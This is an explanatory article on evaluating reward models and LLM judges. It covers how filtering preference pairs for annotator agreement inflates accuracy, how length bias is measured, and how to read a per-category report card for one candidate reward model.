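Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored a group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so that agreement reached in a pair's discussion couldn't by itself raise the agreement rate.

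Before the discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held strongly after the discussion. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points left 92 pairs and raised the estimate to 77%. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

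Selecting pairs for agreement makes the labels easier to defend, but it changes the sample. Suppose researchers would split 90–10 on 200 out of 1,000 pairs and 55–45 on the other 800. Two randomly chosen researchers would agree on about 57% of all the pairs, but on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²) if the evaluator keeps only the 200 clear ones. A judge that sides with the majority on the clear pairs and guesses on the rest would match 90% of individual researchers' preferences in the filtered test but only 58% in the full set. The filtered test makes this judge look excellent because it leaves out the 80% of pairs on which the judge guesses.

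The example also shows that a judge can score higher than the rate at which humans agree with each other. The judge scores 90% on pairs where researchers agree with each other only 82% of the time, because it always picks the response that most researchers prefer.

The filter removes close decisions. Two proposals rated two points apart on a five-point scale are usually a good one and a weak one, but a laboratory with many good proposals has to choose between 4s and 5s. Researchers may also agree because they share a bias. If most AI safety researchers undervalue an unfamiliar approach, the filter will keep pairs on which they confidently make the same mistake. Pairs of creative-writing responses chosen for annotator agreement, like those in WritingPreferenceBench, have similar limits.

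The best language model that Baig and colleagues tested, Fable 5, chose the researchers' favorite in 60% of 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points. It did better (69%) on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it chose the favorite in only about 4 of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. Eighteen pairs are very few, but Baig and colleagues also found signs that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. This matters for reward models, which nearly always compare responses to the same prompt.

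### A report card for one reward model

Each method misses something different, so averaging their results hides most of what they show. Suppose a developer choosing a reward model for a general chatbot tests one candidate on 400 pairs of each kind. The last column gives each result minus the rival models' mean, divided by their standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores vary.

| Test | Candidate | Rivals' mean | Rivals' standard deviation | Rescaled |
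|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: mathematics | 88% | 82% | 4 | +1.5 |
| Correctness: code | 81% | 79% | 4 | +0.5 |
| Correctness: facts | 74% | 82% | 4 | −2.0 |
| Human votes, balanced by length | 65% | 63% | 2 | +1.0 |
| Rubrics: emails and other writing | 72% | 70% | 4 | +0.5 |
| Rubrics: planning | 68% | 70% | 4 | −0.5 |
| Rubrics: health advice | 56% | 55% | 5 | +0.2 |

The candidate's average is 72%, slightly better than the rivals' 71.6%. A developer who saw only the averages might pick it.

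If the policy resembles the one that generated the test responses, the mathematics and code results justify using the candidate to pick a correct response from several attempts, but not to choose between two correct ones.

For the human votes, the developer calculated accuracy separately for votes won by the longer response (78%) and votes won by the shorter one (52%), then averaged the two. Always choosing the longer response would average 50%, so the candidate's 65% is evidence that it predicts something about voters' taste besides length. But the 26-point gap suggests that it also favors long responses, so the developer should expect a policy trained with it to become wordier. Averaging this way controls only for length, so the candidate could still be favoring responses with headings or a confident tone.

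The writing result means that the candidate's scores often match a particular list of items and weights, and anyone who dislikes the list can discount the result. The health result is barely above chance, with a margin of error of about five points. Before attributing this to errors by the candidate, the developer should have physicians read some of the pairs on which it and the rubric differ, because the candidate may have penalized a wrong dose that the rubric didn't cover. Until then, the developer has no grounds for using it to choose between replies about someone's medication.

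The candidate scores lowest on health advice, but its rivals do no better there. Compared with them, it is weakest on facts, and that may matter more than its average score. In PPE's training experiment, Frick and colleagues rescaled each reward model's scores on different categories of votes in a similar way. On nearly every measure, a reward model's low category scores predicted the trained policy's popularity better than its middling or high ones.

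That finding comes from a small experiment and concerns categories of votes, not correctness or rubric domains. It justifies investigating the candidate's −2.0 on facts before training with the candidate, but not rejecting the candidate. The developer could add a factuality check like RewardAgent's and run the fact pairs again, which would take far fewer resources than training a policy and discovering a problem afterwards.
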